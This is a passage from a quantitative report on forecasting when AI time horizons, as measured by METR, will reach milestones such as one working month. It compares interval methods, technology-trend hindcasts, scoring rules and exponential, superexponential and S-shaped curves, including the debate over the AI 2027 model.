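Baseline noise had very little effect, according to METR's January note. The overall 80% interval is about two years wide, around mid-2029. It is this narrow because the analysis gives a low probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. The published interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, would alone give an 80% range of about one year over the roughly seven doublings then remaining.

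Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated the 2024–2025 trend separately. On that trend, about half the probability falls in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in this extrapolation because it is based on so few models.

The paper gives two different end dates for its main interval. The introduction puts the milestone between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while the discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Only the second is two years wide and centred on mid-2029, so it is probably the intended one. The January note differs again, summarising the extrapolated date as 2030. Anyone who quotes the interval should say which version they are using.

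Every version of the interval leaves out possible future changes in the trend and doubts about how well the tasks represent real work. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to these two sources.

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can check the calculation. One contractor who had written tasks for the suite did so in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*. The contractor was uneasy that METR paid task writers more for longer human times, and reran the regression using only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The trend still reached month-long tasks before 2030, or before 2028 using only models since GPT-4o. Random resampling can't test this suspicion, because every resample draws on the same estimated lengths.

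### One model from human times to the date

METR's calculation turns human times into task lengths, then passes and failures into horizons, then horizons into a trend. Each stage passes a single best estimate to the next and drops most of the information about its error. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this loss and suggested methods that combine all three stages into one step.

A joint Bayesian model is the natural candidate. It treats every unknown quantity as uncertain, starts from a prior distribution for each and updates all of them together on the data. For time horizons it could have four linked parts:

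- Each task has an unknown true length. Timed attempts and estimates scatter around it, by the amounts METR measured.
- Each system's chance of passing a task depends on its horizon and the task's true length, with an allowance for families that are unusually easy or hard.
- The horizons scatter around a straight trend line.
- The crossover date follows from the line's level and slope.

Software then draws thousands of complete sets of values in proportion to their probability given the data. Each set contains a line, which gives a date, and the forecaster reads off the quantiles of these dates as in the simulation. The resulting range is called a credible interval, and the date has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the model and the priors.

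Such a model handles several problems from the earlier sections without separate corrections. If systems passed a task estimated at 20 hours as often as they pass shorter ones, the model would tend to lower that estimate. A system that passed nearly everything would get a horizon estimate with a long upper tail and would influence the slope less than a well-measured system. The model would also separate the scatter around the line into real differences between systems and measurement error, which ordinary regression combines.

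Some of METR's tests suggest how to build a joint model. METR compared versions of the success curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting it from the others. A version with one steepness for all systems predicted best, so the joint model probably shouldn't estimate each system's steepness independently. METR also tried a version in which repeated attempts at the same task share a success rate, because eight attempts at one task give less information than single attempts at eight different tasks.

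As of March 2026, METR had not explored Bayesian models thoroughly, but it thought they were unlikely to move horizons outside the published intervals. It uses a simpler approach partly to limit computing time. Reproducing its January results took about 300,000 fits of the success curve, mostly for the bootstrap, and anything more elaborate would run more slowly. Moss has since published a Bayesian reanalysis, whose dates depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

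The priors are the main danger. A forecaster who gives the growth rate a lognormal prior has ruled out zero growth before seeing any data, so the late end will always be finite. With a prior that allows zero or negative growth, the late end is finite only if the data bring the probability of "never" below 2.5%. On a series as short as the invented one, the choice of prior could determine whether the interval has a late end. The forecaster can check this by refitting the model with a second reasonable prior and comparing the late dates. If they differ by years, the forecaster should publish both and state the priors, since the data are too weak to show which prior is better.

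## How far real trends stray from their extrapolations

Apart from the allowance for the fit window, the ranges so far reflect how precisely the data determine a straight line. They leave out future years when progress is faster or slower than the trend. These deviations accumulate, so the ranges are too narrow, especially for distant dates.

AI trends are too young to show how large extrapolation errors usually get, but many older technologies have records of 10 to 40 years. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses such records to measure these errors. Figures below without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

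### Noise that fades and shocks that stay

Let y be the logarithm of the measured quantity and μ its average yearly growth. The usual regression treats the data as a fixed line plus temporary noise:

y in year t = starting value + μt + noise in year t

The noise in one year has no effect on the next year's. If a system comes out one doubling above the line this year, the best forecast for next year still falls on the old line.

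A random walk with drift adds the noise to the previous value instead:

y in year t = y in year t−1 + μ + shock in year t

Here, if this year's level is one doubling higher than expected, the forecast for every future year also rises by one doubling.

The two models can fit the same past data about equally well, but their forecast errors are very different. If the growth rate is known exactly, the fixed line's error is the same size one year ahead as nine years ahead. Under the random walk, independent yearly shocks with standard deviation K add up to a typical error of K√τ after τ years. If K is one doubling, the typical error is one doubling after one year, two after four years and three after nine.

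Time horizons probably contain both kinds of error. Luck on a few long tasks raises one model's reading but not the next one's, while a better training method also improves later models because developers build on it. The distinction also affects which starting level to use. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, while the earlier argument for starting from the fitted line relied on the large measurement error in single horizons. The more of a system's lead over the line comes from lasting improvements, the more weight the forecast should give to that system's own reading.

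### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond forecast by taking the average yearly change over the last m years and adding it to the latest value once for each year ahead. The average depends only on the first and last values in the window, because the intermediate ones cancel.

The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and a forecast τ years ahead multiplies that error by τ, which gives a squared error of K²τ²/m. The shocks still to come add K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent, so the expected squared error, in units of K², is

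τ + τ²/m

The term τ comes from future shocks and would remain even if the record were infinitely long. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon, τ, is as long as the record, m.

K is also estimated from the same m changes, so a short record can understate how volatile a technology is. The errors divided by the estimated K√(τ + τ²/m) therefore follow a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has longer tails than a normal distribution. The table shows the effect for records of five and 16 yearly changes.

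| Years ahead | Shocks (τ) | Trend error (τ²/m), 5 changes | Trend error, 16 changes | 95% range, 5 changes | 95% range, 16 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.06 | ±3.0 K | ±2.2 K |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | ±8.8 K | ±5.5 K |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 6.3 | ±15.2 K | ±8.6 K |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 25 | ±27.8 K | ±14.3 K |

When the trend is estimated from five changes, error in that estimate accounts for most of the squared error ten years out, but with 16 changes, shocks still account for most of it.

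### What happened in 53 technologies

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The technologies include transistors, solar panels, milk and many industrial chemicals. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

Farmer and Lafond then ran hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data as if the later data were unknown. For each technology, they started in every possible year, estimated the trend from the previous five changes, and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts, but many share data, so together they provide far less evidence than 6,391 independent tests would. To judge significance, they therefore generated thousands of artificial datasets of the same shape and ran the same hindcasts on them.

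The squared errors grew with distance roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, but they were about twice as large as this simple formula predicts. The best explanation found was autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another fast year, so good and bad years cancel less than they would if they were independent. An added parameter, θ, carries part of each year's shock into the next. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors across all 20 forecast distances and implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring years.

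The value θ = 0.63 is partly a correction factor. Farmer and Lafond chose it to match the forecast errors, but the average of the values estimated from individual histories is only 0.25. The histories are too short to estimate θ well for any single technology, and some of the autocorrelation may come from using yearly average costs. For a practical forecast, the size of the errors matters more than their cause. With θ = 0.63, a distant forecast from a long record needs error bars about 38% wider than the simple formula gives.

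Solar panels are an example of how much autocorrelation can matter. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in panel cost, which fell by about 10% a year with a K of 0.15 in natural logarithms. They estimated a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same inputs give 1.3% without autocorrelation.

Increasing m, the length of the record used for each forecast, from 4 to 16 reduced the errors about as much as it should if growth rates were constant. This is some evidence for a long fit window, since old data from a process that had ended would have made the forecasts worse. But it applies to the average technology and doesn't rule out a real break in METR's series.

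The hindcasts also include technologies whose trends changed course. Farmer and Lafond left these cases in, so their error bars already allow for breaks of ordinary size and frequency. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted, although few of the histories are long enough to test this.

Their results probably make extrapolation look somewhat more accurate than it is. They selected the 53 technologies by looking at the full histories, including the years they were treating as unknown. A forecaster in 1970 could not have excluded the technologies that were about to stop improving. Researchers may also be more likely to publish a cost history when the technology succeeded.

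### Faster trends are noisier

The yearly noise is larger for technologies that improve faster. A straight line through the 53 technologies gives

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly improvement

with both quantities in natural logarithms, and explains 87% of the variation in K. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

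If K is about 0.76 times the growth rate, faster trends also have larger shocks, which limits how much their speed helps with dates. Dividing the error in the level by the growth rate gives the error in time, so shocks alone give a standard error of about 0.76√τ years for a milestone τ years away, whatever the technology. That is 1.1 years for a milestone two years away and 2.1 years for one eight years away. A trend that doubles every four months reaches a given milestone sooner than one that doubles every two years, but its date may be no more precise than the slower trend's date for a lower milestone the same number of years away.

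Only five of the technologies improved by more than 0.12 a year, though (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing), so the relation at high speeds depends on very few cases. When Farmer and Lafond instead fitted a straight line to the logarithms of K and speed, K rose less than proportionally with speed.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

Extrapolating from something that drives progress may reduce the error. The best known version is the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the hindcasts with this method on 51 technologies.

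The comparison gave the experience curve a large advantage by assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly. Even so, the curve's errors were only slightly smaller than those of a plain time trend. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction by a similar amount.

The reason is that cumulative production tends to grow smoothly. If yearly production grows by about 10% with random ups and downs, the growth rate of the cumulative total fluctuates only about a fifth as much as that of yearly production. The total then rises almost in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it contains hardly any information that the date doesn't. The experience curve would do better if production fluctuated more, because the fluctuations would help to identify production's effect on cost.

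A forecaster might similarly plot time horizons against cumulative computing power instead of release date. This would probably narrow the range very little if computing power grew steadily, and it would also require a forecast of computing power. It could still help in exploring what happens if investment changes. Lafond and colleagues see the same use for experience curves in policy, provided that production really causes costs to fall.

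### When a noisy path first reaches the milestone

Dividing by the growth rate is only an approximation, because a random path can reach the milestone level early, fall back and reach it again. Forecasters usually want the first-passage time, which is the date when the path first reaches that level. Once a system with a 167-hour horizon exists, a weaker system released later doesn't undo the milestone.

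For a random walk in continuous time with a known positive drift, the first-passage time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. With n doublings to go, growth of μ doublings a year and yearly noise of K doublings, its density is

f(t) = n / (K√(2πt³)) × exp(−(n − μt)² / (2K²t))

The exponential is largest near t = n/μ, the date given by the crossover formula. The distribution has a mean of n/μ and a variance of nK²/μ³. Its longer tail is toward late dates, because a run of bad shocks delays the milestone and leaves more time for further shocks, while a run of good ones brings it sooner and leaves less.

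In the running example, 4.97 doublings remain, at a rate of 2.79 a year. Suppose for now that K is one doubling. The mean time to the milestone is still 650 days, which gives 5 September 2027, with a standard deviation of 174 days. The median is about three weeks earlier, in mid-August, and the 95% range runs from early December 2026 to mid-October 2028. That range accounts only for future shocks, but it is 75% wider than the range from METR's published intervals for the starting level and doubling time together.

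Under this distribution, the path has a 50% chance of being above 167 hours on 5 September 2027 and a 55% chance of having reached 167 hours at some point by then. The second figure is higher because some paths cross 167 hours and then fall back.

With a known positive drift, every path eventually reaches the milestone, and the mean is finite. In the earlier case, the mean was not finite because the normally distributed growth rate could be close to zero. The same problem arises here if the drift is uncertain.

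### Time horizons as an illustration

METR's series grows faster than any in Farmer and Lafond's dataset. In their fastest case, DNA sequencing, cost fell by 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, halving about every ten months. On the same scale, a time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows by 1.22 a year, and one that doubles every 130.8 days grows by 1.94. Applying Farmer and Lafond's relations to time horizons therefore means extrapolating beyond their data, and from costs to a different kind of quantity.

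At the faster rate, the straight-line relation gives a K of 2.15 doublings and the logarithmic one gives 1.2. In METR's own data, horizons grew by 1.6 doublings a year from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2.1 from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. If those differences are random, K is about 0.9. That estimate is very rough, because three intervals are barely enough to estimate a standard deviation, some of the variation is measurement error, and the steady rise in the growth rate could be an acceleration rather than noise. A K of one doubling is reasonable only as an illustration.

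The whole formula can now give a range of dates. The record since GPT-4's release covers 2.7 years, so m is 2.7, and the starting level has its own standard error of 0.54 doublings. A date T years after the start belongs to the 95% range if

(4.97 − 2.79T)² ≤ 1.96² × [K²(T + T²/2.7) + 0.54²]

This has the same form as Fieller's inequality, with the accumulating shocks added. It treats K as known and ignores the small difference between the first crossing and the level on a given day.

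| Yearly noise (K) | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | January 2027 | July 2028 |
| 1 doubling | October 2026 | December 2029 |
| 2.15 doublings | June 2026 | about 2062 |

With a K of one doubling, the range is just over three years wide, compared with 13 months when it included only METR's published intervals. Part of the increase comes from past shocks, which leave an error of 0.61 doublings a year in a growth rate estimated over 2.7 years. That is about twice the error in METR's interval and somewhat less than the 0.81 from the choice of fit window. The 0.61 and 0.81 overlap because shocks are one reason that different windows give different slopes, so a forecaster shouldn't simply add them.

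The late end of the range depends heavily on the noise level, which nobody has measured well. At the noise level in the last row, 2.7 years of data are barely enough to show that the trend is rising, so the late end could be almost anywhere, and 2062 is not a serious forecast.

### One year of METR's trend

A hindcast can also test the AI trend itself. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes, on 24 February 2025. A forecaster could then have extended that horizon at the long-run doubling time of 207 days. The table compares this extrapolation with the enlarged suite's values for later frontier models.

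| System | Days later | Extrapolated horizon | Measured horizon | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 71 min | 121 min | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 80 min | 101 min | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 104 min | 214 min | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 150 min | 320 min | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.2 h | 12 h | 1.9 |

All five measurements are above the extrapolation, and the gap grew over time. Kwa and colleagues gave an interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which puts the extrapolated time horizon for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, at 2.7 to 4.2 hours. The measured 12 hours is almost three times the upper end. At 207 days per doubling, AI would have reached 12 hours about 13 months later than it did.

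The change of task suite explains very little of this. METR measured horizons of 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the old suite. That puts Opus 4.5 1.05 doublings above the extrapolation, compared with 1.10 on the new suite. The new tasks matter more for GPT-5 because they raised its horizon much more. METR's March correction accounts for at most 0.3 of Opus 4.5's gap, and the value for Opus 4.6 already includes it.

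Measurement error explains more of the gap. METR's private-task figure for Opus 4.6, 7 hours 11 minutes, is still 1.2 doublings above the extrapolation, and adding the noise correction reduces the gap to 0.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measurement could also have been too low, but that would raise every gap in the table by the same amount, so it can't explain why the gap widened. The published intervals for the two models imply a combined standard error of about 0.7 doublings, so measurement error alone would rarely produce a gap of 1.9.

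That leaves faster growth as the most likely source of roughly one doubling. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated shorter doubling times. Their data on models from 2024 gave 143 days, which extrapolates to 5.3 hours for February 2026. Their estimate from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with human time estimates, was about 70 days, which extrapolates to 31 hours, far too long. They had warned that the benchmark's time estimates were too short for the easiest bugs, which would make growth look too fast.

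Another benchmark points to a moderately faster trend. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about five months between June 2023 and February 2026 on a different set of tasks. A single curve fits the whole period well, which suggests that growth was already faster than the long-run average before 2025 and didn't suddenly jump that year. This is weaker evidence than METR's timed attempts because a language model estimated how long the tasks take humans.

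A forecaster who had allowed for shocks would have done better, even assuming 207 days per doubling. At that growth rate, Farmer and Lafond's logarithmic relation gives a K of 0.84 doublings. Combining a year of such shocks with the measurement errors and the error in the slope gives a 95% range of about 40 minutes to 14 hours, which includes the measured 12 hours near its upper end.

The range was so wide that it would have included almost any plausible outcome, so this shouldn't count as a success for the method. One year of data is also too little to distinguish a faster trend from a run of favorable shocks. This matters for the next forecast because a faster trend would keep widening the gap, while past shocks would leave it where it is. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours was at least 1.9 doublings above the same extrapolation. In late June, GPT-5.6 Sol's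 horizon of 11.3 hours under METR's standard scoring was only 1.1 doublings above it. Both measurements are too close to the task suite's ceiling to show whether the trend is faster.

### A compute trend that slowed

Extrapolations of AI trends can also overshoot. In the early example from the first section, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in 2018 that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. That is 3.5 doublings a year, or annual growth by a factor of 11.5. Four more years at that rate would have multiplied training compute by almost 18,000.

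*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is slower than the 2018 trend. At that pace, four years bring eight doublings, or a factor of 256. Extrapolating the 2018 trend over four years gives a figure about 70 times too high, and a milestone that it put four years away would take about seven.

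The two studies selected their systems differently, so not all of the gap is due to a change in growth. Amodei and Hernandez looked at the largest runs, and a few exceptional ones late in the period could make the fitted trend much steeper. Whether the gap comes from selection or a change in growth, it is a reason for caution about METR's shorter fit windows. The 2018 trend was based on about six years of data and many doublings, more than METR has for its fast phase since 2024, yet its doubling time poorly predicted growth in the following years.

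These two cases show misses in both directions, but they are weak evidence of how often misses occur. People remember the trends that bent sharply, and few people write about the ones that continued as expected. Farmer and Lafond's exhaustive hindcasts are therefore better evidence of typical errors, even though the technologies they cover are less similar to AI.

### Scoring the intervals

A forecaster who publishes many intervals can check their coverage, the share that contain the outcome, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals. Measuring coverage takes many forecasts, because even if a method's 95% intervals contain the outcome only 80% of the time, there is an 11% chance that ten independent intervals all contain it. The five comparisons in the METR table provide much less information than five independent ones would, because they share a starting point and a doubling time.

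Lafond and colleagues use a more detailed check called the probability integral transform. For each past forecast, they find the outcome's percentile in the predicted distribution. If the distributions are right, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100. They cluster at both extremes if the distributions are too narrow, and at one extreme if the forecasts are biased. Opus 4.6 was at about the 96th percentile of the wide distribution above, but would be far beyond the 99.9th in a distribution based on the slope interval alone.

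Coverage alone rewards vagueness, since a range from tomorrow to the year 3000 will almost always succeed. The interval score corrects this by charging for width as well as for misses. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome x with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains x, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit of distance adds 40 times as much to the score as a unit of width.

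The factor 2/α makes honesty the best strategy. Raising the upper end of the interval by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, but removes 2/α points if the outcome lies above that end. When the forecaster has placed the end correctly, this happens with probability α/2, so the expected reduction is also one point. Moving the end either way then makes the expected score worse.

For Opus 4.6, the calculation works best in doublings. The range of 2.7 to 4.2 hours is 0.64 doublings wide and misses the outcome by 1.5 doublings, so it scores about 61. The range of 40 minutes to 14 hours is 4.35 doublings wide and contains the outcome, so it scores 4.35. Had the outcome been 3.5 hours, the narrow range would have scored better, with 0.64 against 4.35. A single result can't show which method is better, so a forecaster should compare average scores over many dates and several series.

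Forecasts of the level on a fixed date are easier to score than forecasts of the date itself. If a forecaster's range of dates for the 167-hour milestone ends in 2029, nobody can fully score it in 2026. Scoring only the milestones that AI has already reached would favour forecasters who expected fast progress, because the sample would still be missing the late milestones. A forecaster can avoid this by also publishing a range for METR's measured horizon at the end of each intervening year. The forecast should specify the task suite, the scoring rule and how to count a reading at the ceiling.

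## What changes when the curve is not exponential

Every range so far is based on the assumption that the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though random shocks can push progress off it. If the doubling time steadily shortens or lengthens, the crossover formula gives the wrong date even when its inputs are right. We can rarely tell from past data whether this is happening, because a gentle curve and a straight line look almost the same over the years already measured and separate only later. Dates and figures below without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

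### Four curves through the same data

Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted METR's results with a joint Bayesian model similar to the one outlined earlier. Its core is the two-parameter logistic model, a standard form of item-response theory:

log-odds of success = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the ability of the AI system, b is the difficulty of the task, and a measures how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. In Moss's version, average difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Each task's difficulty also deviates randomly from that average, unlike in METR's method.

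Ability then follows one of four curves over the systems' release dates:

- On the linear curve, ability rises by the same amount every year. Because difficulty goes up with the logarithm of human time, this means exponential growth in the time horizon.
- On the quadratic curve, ability rises faster each year, so the doubling time shortens.
- The power law can bend in either direction, depending on the data.
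- The saturating curve is S-shaped, and ability levels off at a ceiling.

Moss compared the curves by their expected log predictive density, which measures how much probability a model assigns to results left out of the fit. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points and the curves are almost equally well calibrated, so he regards them as fitting the past equally well. The table gives the average dates, with 95% intervals, at which each curve reaches 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The longer horizon is one possible threshold for AI that could take over a company's coding.

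| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | almost never | | almost never | |

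For the 125-year milestone, the linear interval is 28 months wide and the quadratic one is 44 months wide, but they overlap for only nine months, from June 2031 to March 2032. Publishing either interval alone would leave out most of the other.

The linear curve has the same doubling time as the running example (4.3 months, or 130.8 days), yet it reaches the one-month milestone a year later. One possible explanation is that the two define a month differently. A calendar month has about 730 hours, which is 2.1 doublings more than a working month of 167 hours, and those doublings take nine months at this pace.

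Moss says his intervals are too narrow. He did not have all of METR's raw data, so he treated the human times as known, and he said that modelling their uncertainty could make a big difference. For many tasks, the recorded time is the average of only two or three successful attempts.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The data barely moved his estimate of that date from his prior assumption, so they contained practically no information about it. The power law bent upwards, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown, though only within that model.

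Moss's main fit covers only the systems in METR's newer data. Thomas Kwa of METR, commenting on the post, guessed that the best fits over the whole period since 2019 would be the straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend. When Moss refitted the curves with the older systems included, the scores were even closer together, within about 3 points. But none of the smooth curves fit a visible kink in the older data well, so a break between two exponentials remains possible.

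### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the shape of the curve with a number, d, which it calls the doubling difficulty growth factor. Each doubling of the time horizon takes d times as much progress as the one before. If d is 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less progress than the last. If d is 1, growth is exponential, and if d is above 1, each doubling takes more progress than the last.

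Suppose the next doubling takes a time T₁. The one after it takes T₁d, the third T₁d², and so on, so n doublings take

T = T₁ + T₁d + T₁d² + … + T₁dⁿ⁻¹

This is a geometric series. Multiplying it by d shifts every term one place along, so subtracting dT from T cancels everything except the first term and a final T₁dⁿ. That leaves T(1 − d) = T₁(1 − dⁿ), or

T = T₁ × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is less than 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, and the total time approaches T₁/(1 − d), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. If d is 0.9, the total stays below ten times the length of the first doubling.

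The table shows this for the running example, where the next doubling takes 130.8 days. The last column gives the date by which the horizon becomes infinite.

| d | One working month (4.97 doublings) | 125 work-years (15.5 doublings) | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | March 2027 | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| 0.90 | May 2027 | October 2028 | June 2029 |
| 0.92 | June 2027 | February 2029 | May 2030 |
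| 1.00 | September 2027 | June 2031 | never |
| 1.10 | January 2028 | January 2038 | never |

These values of d move the working-month date by ten months and the 125-year date by ten years. For values close to 1, the total time is roughly T₁ × [n − (1 − d) × n(n − 1)/2], so the effect of a small bend in the curve grows roughly with the square of n, the number of doublings remaining. For distant milestones, that effect therefore exceeds the errors from the starting level and the doubling time. Changing d from 1 to 0.99 moves the working-month date by 13 days and the 125-year date by almost five months.

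The calculation above uses calendar time, but the AI Futures Project applies d to effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and then models how fast effective compute grows. In the group's recent model, raising d from its default of 0.92 to 1 moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of inputs, chosen to produce an early date, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034.

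### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

An earlier version of this model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with the next doubling taking about 4.5 months. The group put a 45% probability on superexponential growth, in which each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

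A computational physicist who went through the code objected to that curve in particular. With these numbers, it becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, wherever it starts. Even if the horizon began at a nanosecond and the milestone were a trillion years, the curve would cross it within 45 months. When someone ran the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for superhuman coders was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. On an exponential with a fixed doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change adds 36 doublings, or more than 13 years.

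The group replied that lowering the starting level while keeping the same next doubling time was the wrong test. If doublings get easier as an AI becomes able to do longer tasks, a system with a shorter horizon should also have a longer next doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to a later date.

The running example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose d is 0.9 and the true starting horizon is 160 minutes instead of 320. If the next doubling still takes 130.8 days, reaching the milestone takes one more doubling at the end of the series, where doublings are shortest. This adds 77 days to the working-month date but only 25 to the 125-year date. If the group's shift applies, the extra doubling comes first and takes 130.8/0.9, or 145 days, so both dates move later by that amount.

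The reply is right about an AI that is actually less capable, but the physicist's arithmetic seems the better guide for a measurement error that all systems share. Such an error doesn't change the measured doubling time, so the forecaster has no reason to lengthen it, and the date depends little on the starting level.

A similar pattern appears in Moss's results for 80% success. He calculated them for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a randomly chosen task. The second definition is stricter and lowers the time horizon by roughly a factor of ten or more. On the linear curve, using it delays both milestones by 20 months. On the quadratic curve, it delays the one-month date by 11 months and the 125-year date by 10 months. The size of the shift is doubtful, since METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that its 80% horizons should,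 if anything, rise by about 20%.

The physicist also pointed out that the code gave the starting horizon and the 10% figure no uncertainty, and that even the "exponential" version was superexponential, because the model added a speed-up from AI helping with AI research. When he ran the model backwards, its superexponential curve did not match METR's earlier measurements. He also fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. The curves were nearly identical over the past data, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

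The group accepted some of this. It found that a bug had made AI's help with research grow too fast in the model, and fixing that alone made the median date for superhuman coders nine months later. With one forecaster's settings, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. After the fix, the superexponential curve matched the past better, though the group admitted this was partly luck, since it had not checked the match before publishing. Later versions of the model also treat d as uncertain.

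The group kept the superexponential case and said it should have given it a probability above 45%. It relied less on the recent speed-up in METR's data than on two general arguments. One is that long tasks draw repeatedly on the same few skills, such as planning, splitting up work and catching mistakes, so an AI that improves at those for one-month tasks should improve at four-month tasks too. Short tasks depend more on many separate pieces of knowledge. This argument is plausible, but the 10% figure came from judgement. One of the group's forecasters estimated the difficulty of successive doublings by intuition and expected a substantial bend only at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. If he is right, a constant d makes the curve bend too early.

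### Systems with no longest task

The other argument comes from Kwa and colleagues at METR. They point out that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, would have an infinite 80% horizon, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any task length. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if people ever build such a system, growth in the horizon must at some point become faster than exponential.

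The argument holds only if the success rate stays above the threshold however long the task is. Suppose an AI system makes a fatal mistake in 1% of its working hours. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is 0.99^t, which falls to one half at 69 hours. If developers halve the error rate, the horizon doubles to 138 hours. If the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the horizon therefore grows exponentially, but it stays finite as long as any risk of a fatal error remains. People also fail more often on long tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

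A system might escape this limit by noticing its mistakes and trying again. The AI Futures Project gives the example of human coders sped up 100 times, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the coders could recognise when one worked, they would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This works only for tasks whose results can be checked reliably.

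Even if the argument holds, the trend could remain exponential well past 167 hours and turn upwards only just before AGI. Kwa and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect an earlier change. They think AI will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the time left until horizons reach one month. In the running example, about half of the doublings fall between tens of hours and one month.

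### S-curves

Growth could also slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. Such a curve looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then flattens towards a ceiling. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past.

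The curve's root-mean-square error against the measured horizons was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair, because their curve has an extra adjustable parameter and they chose it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes, giving GPT-2 a horizon of 200 seconds instead of 2 adds less to the total error than missing GPT-5's horizon by 10%, so a fit of this kind nearly ignores the data from before 2024.

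They also proposed a two-part curve that multiplies the basic language model's ability by the benefit of training it to reason. Each part follows its own S-curve, with inflection points in November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. They proved for a simplified version that a product of staggered S-curves can grow roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. On this view, past exponential growth came from a series of breakthroughs, and it will end unless another arrives. The paper also appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

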